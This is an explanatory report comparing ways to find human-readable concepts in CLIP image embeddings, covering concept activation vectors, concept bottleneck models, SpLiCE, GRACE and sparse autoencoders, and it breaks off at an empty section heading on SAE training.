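# Finding concepts in CLIP embeddings: sparse autoencoders compared with predefined concept sets

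## What it means to find concepts in CLIP embeddings without a concept dataset

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. An image and a fitting caption get similar embeddings. Engineers use CLIP embeddings to search picture collections, guide image generators and provide input to classifiers. An embedding has 512 or 768 numbers, depending on the version of CLIP, and nobody can tell from reading them that the picture shows a striped cat in snow.

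Researchers therefore try to rewrite the embedding in terms of concepts, meaning properties of images that a person can recognise and name, such as "striped" or "snow". They can choose the concepts in advance, which gives a predefined concept set, sometimes backed by a concept dataset of examples that people have labelled for the presence or absence of each concept. Or they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few active units out of many, and then look at what those hidden units, called features, respond to. A feature may or may not match a concept, so researchers have to check. SAEs are attractive because nobody has to supply the concepts, although how far this is true depends on how much human language went into training CLIP.

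### How CLIP puts images and captions in one space

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs they collected from the internet. A linear projection maps each encoder's output into a shared space, and every vector is then scaled to length one, so each embedding is a point on a high-dimensional sphere. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

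Training is contrastive. The procedure takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in the original work), computes all N × N similarities between images and captions, and adjusts both encoders to raise the N similarities of true pairs and lower the rest. With image embeddings $x_i$ and caption embeddings $y_i$, half of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

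and the other half does the same from caption to image. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss separates near misses. In CLIP it ended at 0.01, where a caption whose cosine similarity is 0.05 higher than a rival's counts for about 150 times as much.

Because of this training, we can use text to measure what an image contains. For example, to sort photographs into cats and dogs without any labelled photographs, we embed the phrases "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and label each photograph with the phrase whose embedding is closer to the photograph's.

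Images and captions occupy separate regions of CLIP's shared space, however. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 captioned images on a sphere of radius 1 and found that the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart. Each region is a narrow cone. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 between two image embeddings and 0.51 between two text embeddings, compared with about zero for randomly chosen directions. The loss permits this separation because it only ranks captions against one another, so the right caption can still rank first even when all the captions are far from the image.

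Researchers disagree about why the gap arises. Liang and colleagues attributed it to the random starting weights, which place the two encoders' embeddings in different cones, and to a training process that keeps them apart. But *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that the gap appears even in models that start without one, and traces it to only a few dimensions of the embedding. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two separate encoders identical starting weights and fed both of them altered views of the same handwritten digits, so that neither the starting weights nor the type of data could explain a difference. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings split almost immediately. The loss itself therefore helps cause the gap, at least at the temperature CLIP uses. *Is the Modality Gap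 a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) reports that closing the gap has no consistent effect on performance.

Because of the gap, the text embedding of "snow" is not simply the direction that snow adds to an image embedding. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) rewrites an image embedding as a sum of a few word embeddings with positive weights, and such a sum always lies in the cone of the text embeddings. To correct for the gap, SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from the image embeddings and the average word embedding from the word embeddings before comparing the two. SAE researchers who want to match features to words make similar corrections.

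### Why single coordinates are hard to read

Examining the 768 coordinates of a CLIP embedding one at a time need not reveal concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that some spaces have no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the network makes the coordinate axes more special than any other directions. The CLIP loss does not favor particular axes, since it depends only on dot products. Applying the same rotation to all image and text embeddings changes their coordinates but preserves every similarity, so the loss gives no reason to expect a single coordinate to stand for a concept such as snow.

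Individual units are somewhat easier to interpret inside a network. Activation functions act on each unit separately, which makes units more likely to line up with properties of the input, and some do. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by having properties share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to pass five properties through two dimensions. When all five properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and spread them out like the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, because a property that is present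 makes its neighbours look slightly present too, but the interference is a small problem if properties seldom occur together. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the dimension, so a CLIP embedding with 768 dimensions could in principle hold many more than 768 concepts.

This is the usual argument for giving an SAE many more features than the embedding has coordinates, but it should not be relied on too heavily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic units do not prove superposition. Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, can also recover interpretable features where there is no superposition. An SAE that works well on CLIP is therefore weak evidence for the superposition theory that inspired it.

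### The assumption that concepts add up

SpLiCE and SAEs share a stronger assumption, which is that concepts are directions and that an embedding is roughly their sum:

$$x \approx b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, each $d_k$ is a dictionary vector (the direction for one word or feature), and each $a_k$ is that vector's strength, which is zero for nearly all $k$. SpLiCE uses word embeddings as its dictionary vectors, while an SAE learns its own.

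Bhalla and colleagues tested the linearity assumption on a toy case. They pasted two images into opposite corners of a blank canvas, embedded the result, and found the mixture of the two images' separate embeddings that came closest to it. The mixture was nearly half of each, with weights between 0.42 and 0.48. Its cosine similarity to the combined image's embedding was about 0.76, and the equivalent figure for two captions joined end to end was 0.88. They read this as preliminary evidence for linearity, which seems fair, but a cosine of 0.76 is still an angle of about 40 degrees. Two images in separate corners are also an easier case than "striped" and "cat", which occupy the same pixels.

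*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) found that the embedding of an attribute combined with a noun is often approximately the sum of two vectors, one for each part. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) found that embeddings from three families of image models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, split only partly into a sum of near-perpendicular parts, one for each concept. Models with more of this structure did better on new combinations of concepts. The paper also proved that, under specific assumptions about training, a model must have this structure if its linear classifiers generalize reliably to every new combination.

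So the assumption is a workable approximation, but it doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the right directions. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings tolerably well, and *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether SAEs recover the "true" concept directions.

### The claim, and what each method does without

In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) argue that earlier concept-based methods depend on manually curated datasets, and that self-supervised SAE training removes this need. The training is self-supervised because the SAE learns by reconstructing the embeddings it receives, so the data itself provides the training signal. They write that the method "limits predefined concept sets in favor of natural concept emergence". Natural concept emergence is the claim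 that this training produces features that match concepts, even though no concepts are supplied. "Limits" is more accurate here than "replaces" would be.

A concept list written in advance may include concepts that CLIP's embeddings don't capture, or that aren't even visible in an image. For this reason, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, train the SAE first and name its features afterwards. They also acknowledge that sparsity does not guarantee interpretable features. The training objective does not measure interpretability, so experiments are needed to determine whether interpretable features emerge.

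Finding concepts "without a concept dataset" can mean doing so without labelled examples of each concept, without a list of concept names, without class labels for a task such as telling bird species apart, or without any language supervision. The strength of the claim depends on which of these a method does without. The table compares four methods on these points, as applied to CLIP. Concept activation vectors are directions that separate images containing a concept from images lacking it. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that scores concepts first and predicts the class from those scores alone; the "label-free" kind takes its concepts from a language model.

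| Method | Labelled examples of each concept | List of concept names | Class labels for a task | Language supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vectors | Needed | Needed; the user chooses the concepts | Not needed to find the direction | Through CLIP's own training |
| Label-free CBMs | Not needed | Needed; a language model writes one for each task | Needed to train the classifier | CLIP's text encoder and a language model |
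| SpLiCE | Not needed | Needed; one fixed vocabulary for all tasks | Not needed | CLIP's text encoder |
| SAEs | Not needed | Not needed for training, needed for the usual way of naming features | Not needed | Through CLIP's own training, and its text encoder for naming |

CLIP's text encoder, not SAEs, made it possible to find concepts without labelled examples. Encoding the word "snow" gives a direction for snow. This saves a lot of labour. ImageNet, a collection labelled by object category, took more than 25,000 workers to annotate 14 million images, according to OpenAI's web page *CLIP*. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses the text encoder this way, averaging the embeddings of a set of captions for each concept into one concept vector. Bhalla and colleagues correctly say that SpLiCE also works "without concept datasets", although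 it decomposes every image into a "predetermined set of concepts" made up of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of web captions.

An SAE learns features without a predefined list of concepts, but naming those features still requires a vocabulary. Rao and colleagues choose names from 20,000 common English words. Zaigrajew and colleagues use SpLiCE's vocabulary and check the matches by hand. Because the SAE learns its features before they are named, a concept missing from the vocabulary may still have its own feature, with a poor name or none, whereas SpLiCE can represent that concept only as a mixture of other words.

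Every method in the table depends on language supervision, because CLIP learned from captions. Radford and colleagues gathered those captions by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries, built around every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They call this "natural language supervision", though earlier researchers had described similar learning as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. An SAE trained on CLIP embeddings is self-supervised only in its own training step. If one of its features matches "snow", part of the reason may be that CLIP arranged its images according to captions that millions of people wrote. Rao and colleagues rely on this when they expect a successful SAE's dictionary vectors to resemble the embeddings of words that CLIP learned from captions.

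### What "natural" could mean

Zaigrajew and colleagues do not define "natural", and the word can have at least three meanings that experiments can test. This report covers those experiments after the methods.

Finding a concept may mean finding a feature that people recognise. Researchers can test this by showing volunteers the images that activate a feature most strongly and asking what they have in common, or by comparing the feature's activations with human annotations. The second test needs a concept dataset, even though training the features did not.

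Finding concepts may also mean finding features that recur. If a second SAE with a different random start finds the same features, they probably reflect something in the embeddings. Otherwise, the first set depended heavily on chance. Elhage and colleagues use a similar intuition when they try to define a network's features. They suggest that the interesting ones seem to form reliably across models, and that "cat" and "car" seem like units in a way that a blend of the two does not.

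"Natural" could also mean that CLIP's behaviour depends on the features. To check this, researchers can change the strength of a single feature, rebuild the embedding and test whether its similarity to captions, or the output of a classifier that runs on it, changes as expected for that concept. An SAE can rebuild embeddings accurately and still divide them into features that fail this test.

These meanings do not always coincide. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to define features as properties that humans understand, giving the example of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model. If it relied on a chemical structure that no chemist had yet described, that structure would be as real a part of the model as any other, even though nobody would recognise it.

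## Starting from a predefined concept set

A researcher who wants to know whether a network represents stripes can begin by specifying what stripes are. The oldest way is to use labelled pictures. More recently, researchers have asked language models to write lists of concepts, or have taken a large vocabulary of common words and applied it to every image. Word lists take far less labour than labelled pictures, but they give the researcher less control over what each concept means.

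### Concepts from labelled pictures

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) define a concept by a set of examples. To find a vector for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary and points towards the striped examples.

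The analyst can then test whether the concept influences a prediction. Let $h$ be the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activations $f(x)$, and let $v$ be the CAV, scaled to length one. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is

$$S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

which is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move in the striped direction. The TCAV score (short for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive.

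Even a set of pictures chosen at random yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, against different random photographs. They keep the concept only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers older than CLIP. As expected, "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. "Dotted" also scored highly for zebras at one layer, but failed the significance test. Thirty pictures per concept, taken from a search engine, were enough to show that "arms" mattered more to the "dumbbell" class than the other concepts they tried. A single CAV therefore needs few pictures, but it also picks up whatever else those pictures have in common. When they trained a vector on photographs of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, pinstripes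 ranked highest.

The same steps work on CLIP embeddings. When CLIP classifies without labelled examples, the score for a class is the dot product of the image embedding and the class's text embedding. The gradient of that score with respect to the image embedding is the text embedding, whatever the image. So the TCAV score for a given CAV can only be 0 or 1, and the analyst can use the dot product between the CAV and the text embedding instead.

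Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the concepts into the classifier instead of looking for them afterwards. Each training example has an image $x$, a label for every concept $c$, and the correct answer $y$. One part of the model, $g$, predicts the concepts from the image, and another part, $f$, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so that $\hat{y}=f(g(x))$. The two parts can learn separately, with $f$ using the human labels. They can also learn in sequence, with $f$ using the predictions of $g$, or jointly, by minimising

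$$\text{task loss}+\lambda\cdot\text{concept loss}.$$

Joint training lets a concept's meaning drift a little when this improves the final answer. On bird species, its error rate was 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

The bottleneck is attractive because people can correct it. If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" the model detected is an artefact of the X-ray, she can change that value and $f$ will recompute the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues report that correcting mistaken concepts this way improves accuracy considerably.

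This approach requires training images labelled with each concept. The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs and 112 attributes, which makes about 1.3 million labels. The knee dataset has 36,369 data points and 10 clinical variables, which only radiologists could label. The bird labels were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. This removes errors, but it also lets a network predict "black wings" correctly by recognising a crow, when the model is supposed to use the wings to identify the crow.

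Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to read attributes from an ordinary bird classifier that had no concept training. These got 9.3% of the attribute labels wrong, compared with 3.1% for the jointly trained bottleneck. Concept activation vectors (CAVs) rely on the same kind of linear classifier, so a network may not represent a given concept in a form that a CAV can capture. CLIP may do better than a bird classifier, since captions include many attributes that species labels leave out.

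### Lists written by a language model

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) replaces human annotators with two pretrained models. GPT-3 generates the concepts, and CLIP estimates which images contain them.

The procedure starts from the names of the classes. GPT-3 receives prompts asking for features that help to recognise each class, and a series of filters prunes its answers. CLIP then scores every training image $x_i$ against every remaining concept $t_j$:

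$$P_{ij}=E_I(x_i)\cdot E_T(t_j)$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are the image and text encoders. Column $j$ of this matrix does the job that human labels did for Koh and colleagues. A new layer on top of the network under study learns to produce one unit per concept, with activations that rise and fall across images as that column does. The network under study need not be CLIP. The procedure drops any concept that the layer cannot learn to reproduce well, and a sparse linear layer then learns to predict the classes from the rest.

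The filters matter because a language model may describe a class by properties that a photograph doesn't show. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a similar pipeline on chest X-rays, in which GPT-4o generates the concepts and a medical version of CLIP scores them against the images. It discards concepts longer than 50 characters, concepts with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to a class name or another concept, and concepts whose similarity to every training image is below 0.2. For each remaining concept, it splits the images into two groups by their scores and treats one group as having the concept.

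LaBo (Language in a Bottle), which Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues also published in 2023, similarly generates phrases with GPT-3 and scores images against them with CLIP. It adds a step that narrows a large pool of candidate phrases to a subset that helps tell the classes apart. Label-free bottlenecks are still used as a starting point. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) builds on one, giving GPT-3 three prompts for each of 200 activities and using the CLIP scores directly as the bottleneck.

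These methods need class labels and a new list for every task, and they rely on the language model's selection of relevant concepts. A more serious problem is that high accuracy is weak evidence that a bottleneck works through its concepts, unless the list is short or the final layer is very sparse. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a study in which words drawn at random from the English vocabulary did about as well as lists from a language model. An embedding with 512 numbers is fully determined by its dot products with 512 linearly independent vectors, so a long enough list of words gives the classifier the same embedding in different coordinates, which it can use whatever the words mean.

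### SpLiCE: one vocabulary for every image

SpLiCE replaces the task-specific list with a vocabulary meant to cover everything CLIP might have learned. An optimiser then picks the few words that fit each image.

Bhalla and colleagues take candidate words and phrases from the captions of LAION-400m, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs on which many versions of CLIP were trained. After removing captions marked as unsafe, they prune the candidates so that no two have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also drop any two-word phrase whose embedding has a similarity above 0.9 to the average of its separate words' embeddings, since such a phrase adds nothing to its parts. The most common remaining candidates form the vocabulary of 15,000 words and phrases.

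The next step corrects for the gap between images and text. If $x$ is the image embedding and $t_k$ the embedding of word $k$, SpLiCE computes

$$z=\frac{x-\mu_{\text{img}}}{\lVert x-\mu_{\text{img}}\rVert},\qquad c_k=\frac{t_k-\mu_{\text{con}}}{\lVert t_k-\mu_{\text{con}}\rVert}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{img}}$ is the average embedding of the photographs in MSCOCO, a collection of captioned pictures, and $\mu_{\text{con}}$ is the average over the vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed $\mu_{\text{img}}$ to check whether subtracting it throws away content, and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". The subtraction seems to remove little more than the fact that the input is a photograph from the web.

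With the words $c_k$ as the columns of a matrix $C$, the ideal decomposition uses as few words as possible while staying close to the image:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\lVert w\rVert_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad \cos(z,Cw)\ge 1-\epsilon$$

The expression $\lVert w\rVert_0$ counts the weights that are not zero. Solving this exactly would mean searching through combinations of words, and there are about $10^{35}$ ways to choose ten words out of 15,000. SpLiCE therefore solves an easier problem, which penalises the sum of the weights instead of their number:

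$$\min_{w\ge 0}\lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

This problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best weights. A larger $\lambda$ drives more weights to zero, and Bhalla and colleagues recommend a setting that leaves about 10 to 30 words per image. Adding $\mu_{\text{img}}$ back to $Cw$ and rescaling gives a rebuilt embedding that can be used in place of the original. The method requires no training, only one small optimisation per image.

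The weights cannot be negative because subtracting a concept seldom means anything. Unlike "day", most concepts, such as "tiger", have no opposite. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the reconstruction improved slightly, but the chosen words matched human captions less well.

### When an image can be written as a few words

Bhalla and colleagues also set out four conditions that together guarantee such a decomposition. The first is that each image or caption contains only a few concepts. The second is that CLIP's embeddings depend on those concepts and not on incidental variation, such as lighting, camera orientation or the choice between synonyms. The third is that the embeddings are linear in the concepts, and the fourth is that the image and text encoders give the same vector for the same concepts.

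In outline, the proof uses linearity to write an image embedding as a sum with one vector per concept. The sum has few terms because the image has few concepts. The proof then uses the agreement between the encoders to replace each image vector with the matching text vector. The full proof adds a fifth assumption, that the text vector for a concept is the embedding of the word for it.

Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that the conditions hold exactly in practice. The gap between images and text breaks the agreement between the encoders, which is why SpLiCE centres the embeddings from both. The evidence for linearity is the test with pasted images described earlier. The weights were less even for joined captions, at 0.59 and 0.47. SpLiCE's output suggests that CLIP does not meet the condition of ignoring lighting and camera position. One photograph's decomposition includes "macro shot" and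 another's "blackandwhite bw", so CLIP records something about how a picture was taken.

### A worked example with a missing word

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions. A photograph has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the vocabulary contains "dog" at (1, 0) and "snow" at (0, 1). Without a penalty, the weights are 0.8 for dog and 0.6 for snow. Because the two directions are perpendicular, the penalty subtracts $\lambda$ from each weight until it reaches zero. At $\lambda=0.2$ the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and at $\lambda=0.6$ or above the weight for snow is zero.

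Now take "snow" out of the vocabulary and put in "winter" at (0.6, 0.8), again without a penalty. Only winter can supply the second coordinate, so its weight has to be 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. But winter also adds 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 to the first coordinate, which leaves only 0.35 for dog:

$$0.35\,(1,0)+0.75\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.8,0.6)$$

The weight for dog has fallen by more than half, although the dog in the picture is the same. A missing word thus distorts the weights of words that are in the set, and the reconstruction error doesn't reveal this here because the reconstruction is still perfect.

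Putting "snow" back does not necessarily fix this. The weights for "dog" and "snow" sum to 1.4, and those for "dog" and "winter" sum to 1.1. Both pairs are exact and use two words, so the solver, which penalizes the sum of the weights, chooses "dog" and "winter". SpLiCE's filter for near-duplicates would keep both "snow" and "winter", because their cosine similarity is 0.8, below the cut-off of 0.9. A low weight for a word is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, since a related word may be representing it instead.

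### How much of the embedding survives

To measure what SpLiCE preserves, Bhalla and colleagues classified images with the rebuilt embeddings instead of the originals, using only the class names. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101, from 67% to 66% on SUN397 and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007, and stayed at 96% on STL10. With 512 words per image, ImageNet accuracy matched the original embeddings' 55.2%, but 512 words is too long for a readable explanation.

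The rebuilt embeddings were much less similar to the originals than these accuracies suggest. By cosine similarity, the word vocabulary often did no better than 15,000 random directions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SpLiCE captures the meaning in an embedding and leaves out non-semantic noise. That may be right, but the low similarity could also mean that SpLiCE leaves out visual properties that have no one-word or two-word name. For example, many ImageNet classes are species such as the red-breasted merganser, and accuracy rose significantly when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary.

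The SpLiCE paper also tested a dictionary learned from MSCOCO embeddings, which is similar to an SAE. The word vocabulary did much better at classification, but this comparison favours words because the classifier compares rebuilt embeddings with text embeddings, and SpLiCE builds its embeddings from text. The learned dictionary was slightly better at finding images that match a caption when decompositions used more than 30 concepts.

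The choice of word list made little difference if the list was large and general. A list of 10,000 words from MSCOCO captions performed almost exactly like one of the same size from LAION, while lists of 5,000 words gave lower classification accuracy. Using a list written by a language model made both accuracy and reconstruction significantly worse.

In a small user study, participants saw 20 ImageNet photographs with the six most important concepts according to either SpLiCE, a label-free CBM, or a third method. They rated SpLiCE's concepts as more relevant to the image and more informative. The models had classified all the photographs correctly, so the study did not test how useful the explanations are when a model is wrong.

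### Finding and removing concepts with SpLiCE

Averaging the decompositions of many images gives a summary of a dataset. Bhalla and colleagues did this for CIFAR100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The ten most common concepts in the class "woman" included "bra" and "swimwear", while the only clothing concepts in the top 50 for the class "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They looked through the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

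The manual check was necessary because such a summary mixes the dataset's contents with CLIP's associations. "Lilac flowers" ranked high for monarch butterflies in ImageNet, and nearly half of the validation pictures did contain purple flowers. "Doll" ranked seventh for kimonos, but every picture showed a real person, so the association came from CLIP or its training captions.

Setting a concept's weight to zero removes it from an embedding. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Bhalla and colleagues removed the concepts "glasses" and "eyewear". Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water, they trained a classifier on the decompositions and then removed concepts such as "forest" and "bamboo". Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48%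 to 60%.

### What has followed SpLiCE

In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) keep the fixed vocabulary but compute the weights differently. They object that SpLiCE solves a separate problem for each image and so learns nothing about how concepts relate across images. Their method, GRACE, trains one network that produces the weights for any image.

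GRACE starts with the cosine similarity between the image and every word in the vocabulary. A small network multiplies each similarity by a factor between 0 and 1, mainly to stop long runs of synonyms from all scoring highly, and a softmax turns the results into weights $w$ that sum to one. The rebuilt embedding is

$$\tilde z=w^{\top}CQ$$

where $C$ now holds one word embedding per row and $Q$ is a learned rotation (or reflection). $Q$ moves all the words together into the region where images lie, without changing the angles between them.

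GRACE is trained to keep each rebuilt embedding $\tilde z$ closer to its own original than to any other, and to preserve the similarities between pairs of images. It does not have to reproduce the original embedding exactly, which Peirone and colleagues argue is impossible using words because image and text embeddings are arranged so differently. Two further terms in the loss encourage few concepts per image and similar concepts for images in the same category. The second term uses category labels, such as ImageNet's classes, so GRACE needs some human annotation even though it needs no concept labels. SpLiCE does not use category labels.

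Like SpLiCE's, the vocabulary is predefined. For images, Peirone and colleagues mostly use 18,490 concepts from machine-written captions of ImageNet pictures, and also test 15,000 from LAION. For videos, they use up to 2,139 verbs and nouns from human captions, or 414 concepts listed by GPT-5.4. The table gives their main comparisons with SpLiCE. The image tests use CLIP, and the video tests use a related model, Perception Encoder.

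| Test | Original embeddings | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification without labelled examples, accuracy | 61.9% | 42.9% | 48.0% |
| Right caption ranked first for a COCO image | 51.9% | 32.3% | 41.8% |
| Recognising actions in Charades-Ego videos, mean average precision | 31.3% | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| Agreement of concept weights with human ratings of video similarity, rank correlation | – | 0.51 | 0.56 |
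| Predicting a video's setting from its concept weights, mean average precision | – | 86.1% | 73.3% |

GRACE does better than SpLiCE on images, and its vocabulary doesn't explain the difference, since it still reaches 47.4% on ImageNet with LAION words. But both methods do much worse than the original embeddings, by a far larger margin than Bhalla and colleagues' results on the smaller datasets would suggest. On videos, SpLiCE's weights predict the setting more accurately than GRACE's, but the classifier needs about 633 concepts to do so, compared with 28 for GRACE.

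The rotation adjusts the words to fit the images, but it also moves them away from their ordinary meaning. When Peirone and colleagues left it out and used the words exactly as CLIP embeds them, the weights agreed better with human judgements of similarity (0.54 instead of 0.51, with a 700-word vocabulary), but accuracy at matching videos to text fell.

EXPLAIN-R (2025) uses a captioning model and records how often each concept appears in the captions. It scores higher than GRACE on ImageNet, at 50.8%, but much lower on Flowers102, a dataset of flower species that neither method was trained on (15.5% against 32.1%). Captioning is also slow, and Peirone and colleagues needed about 3,000 GPU hours to caption their video collection for the comparison.

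Later methods build on the older ones. Post-hoc CBMs turn a pretrained model into a concept bottleneck model without retraining it, by projecting its embeddings onto CAV-like vectors. For CLIP, the embedding of a word now often replaces a CAV trained on images.

### How the choice of examples changes the explanation

The best-known criticism of predefined concepts is that the explanation depends on which labelled pictures are used. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained the same scene classifier with concept labels from the ADE20k dataset and then with labels from Pascal, and got very different results. With ADE20k, the classifier seemed to recognise a hockey arena by its grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, it seemed to use "plaything" and "road". The paper also used each dataset to name 123 units of the network,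 and 60 units got very different names. One was "pool table" according to ADE20k and "horse" according to Pascal.

CAVs were no more consistent across datasets. For 32 concepts that both datasets contain, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, close to that of unrelated directions. The vectors still separated images with the concept from images without it reasonably well. Many different boundaries can separate two sets of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a classifier can rely on correlations specific to its dataset. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

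Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using concept datasets that resemble the model's training data, but admit that few such datasets exist. This advice is especially hard to follow for CLIP, whose training images came from all over the web. Concepts defined by words need no labelled images, but results can still depend on the choice of vocabulary. Peirone and colleagues describe GRACE as robust to this choice, which is true on ImageNet, but on Flowers102, replacing the ImageNet-derived vocabulary with LAION's lowers accuracy from 32.1% to 25.1%.

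### Concepts that are hard to learn or detect

Explaining a "bathroom" prediction by "toilet" and "shower" assumes that toilets and showers are easier for the network to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers for the concepts on the features of a standard image network. They measured average precision, adjusted so that rare and common labels are comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a widely used concept dataset, and 37.5% for the scene classes those concepts are supposed to explain. For bird attributes it was 2.3%, compared with 65.9% for bird species. All five leading concepts in the explanation of "bathroom" were harder to learn than "bathroom".

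The proposed remedy is to use only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. This is sensible, but it would rule out most of the labelled concepts in common use. The figures come from one network that is much weaker than CLIP, so they are not estimates of what CLIP can detect.

CLIP handles negation poorly. Bhalla and colleagues put "not" in front of every word in their vocabulary and found that the embeddings of "X" and "not X" had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, or 0.61 after centring. If "not striped" were on a concept list, it would therefore tend to score highly on striped images. The filters in label-free pipelines would not reliably remove it. It is similar enough to real images to pass the test for presence, and the average similarity of 0.87 is just under the 0.9 limit for duplicates. Antonyms are less of a problem. Pairs from a dataset of object states had a similarity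 of 0.72 before centring and 0.14 afterwards.

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants to mark which concepts were present in a photograph. Participants found 72% of the concepts present when they had 8 to check, and 57% when they had 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts. Bhalla and colleagues cite this result as a reason to keep SpLiCE's decompositions short. However, even a short explanation can be of limited use. Participants who saw explanations with 8 concepts guessed the model's output correctly 65% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only example images.

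### What a list guarantees

In a predefined set, each concept already has a name, so nobody has to work out what the images that activate a unit have in common, but the name may fit badly. In GRACE's decompositions of ImageNet, the phrase "casio g" is among the strongest concepts for digital watches, but also for oscilloscopes and cassette players. It seems to stand in for "device with a digital display", much as "winter" stood in for "snow". Peirone and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts may be missing from the vocabulary or hard to put into words.

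A predefined list also makes models easier to compare. If two models use the same concept list, a researcher can directly compare their weights for "snow", or check whether a new version of CLIP associates women with swimwear more or less strongly than the old one. Two separately trained SAEs don't number their features the same way, so a researcher first has to work out which features match.

Finally, with a predefined list, an auditor interested in "glasses" can add the word and be sure of getting a figure for it. What the figure means depends on the method. In the two-dimensional example, direct similarity gives 0.8 for dog, 0.6 for snow and 0.96 for winter, regardless of which other words are on the list. A sparse decomposition with the same three words gives snow a weight of zero. The direct score is safer for auditing a particular concept, but it can be high even when the concept is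 absent. A picture whose embedding is exactly "winter" would score 0.8 for snow even if it contained no snow.

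## Training a sparse autoencoder on CLIP embeddings

SpLiCE uses a fixed dictionary of words, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary vectors from the embeddings. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) draws the same contrast between SpLiCE and the method of Rao and colleagues. The features an SAE learns depend on the training images, the number of features and the rule that keeps most of them inactive, so nobody knows in advance what each feature will respond to.

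### The training procedure

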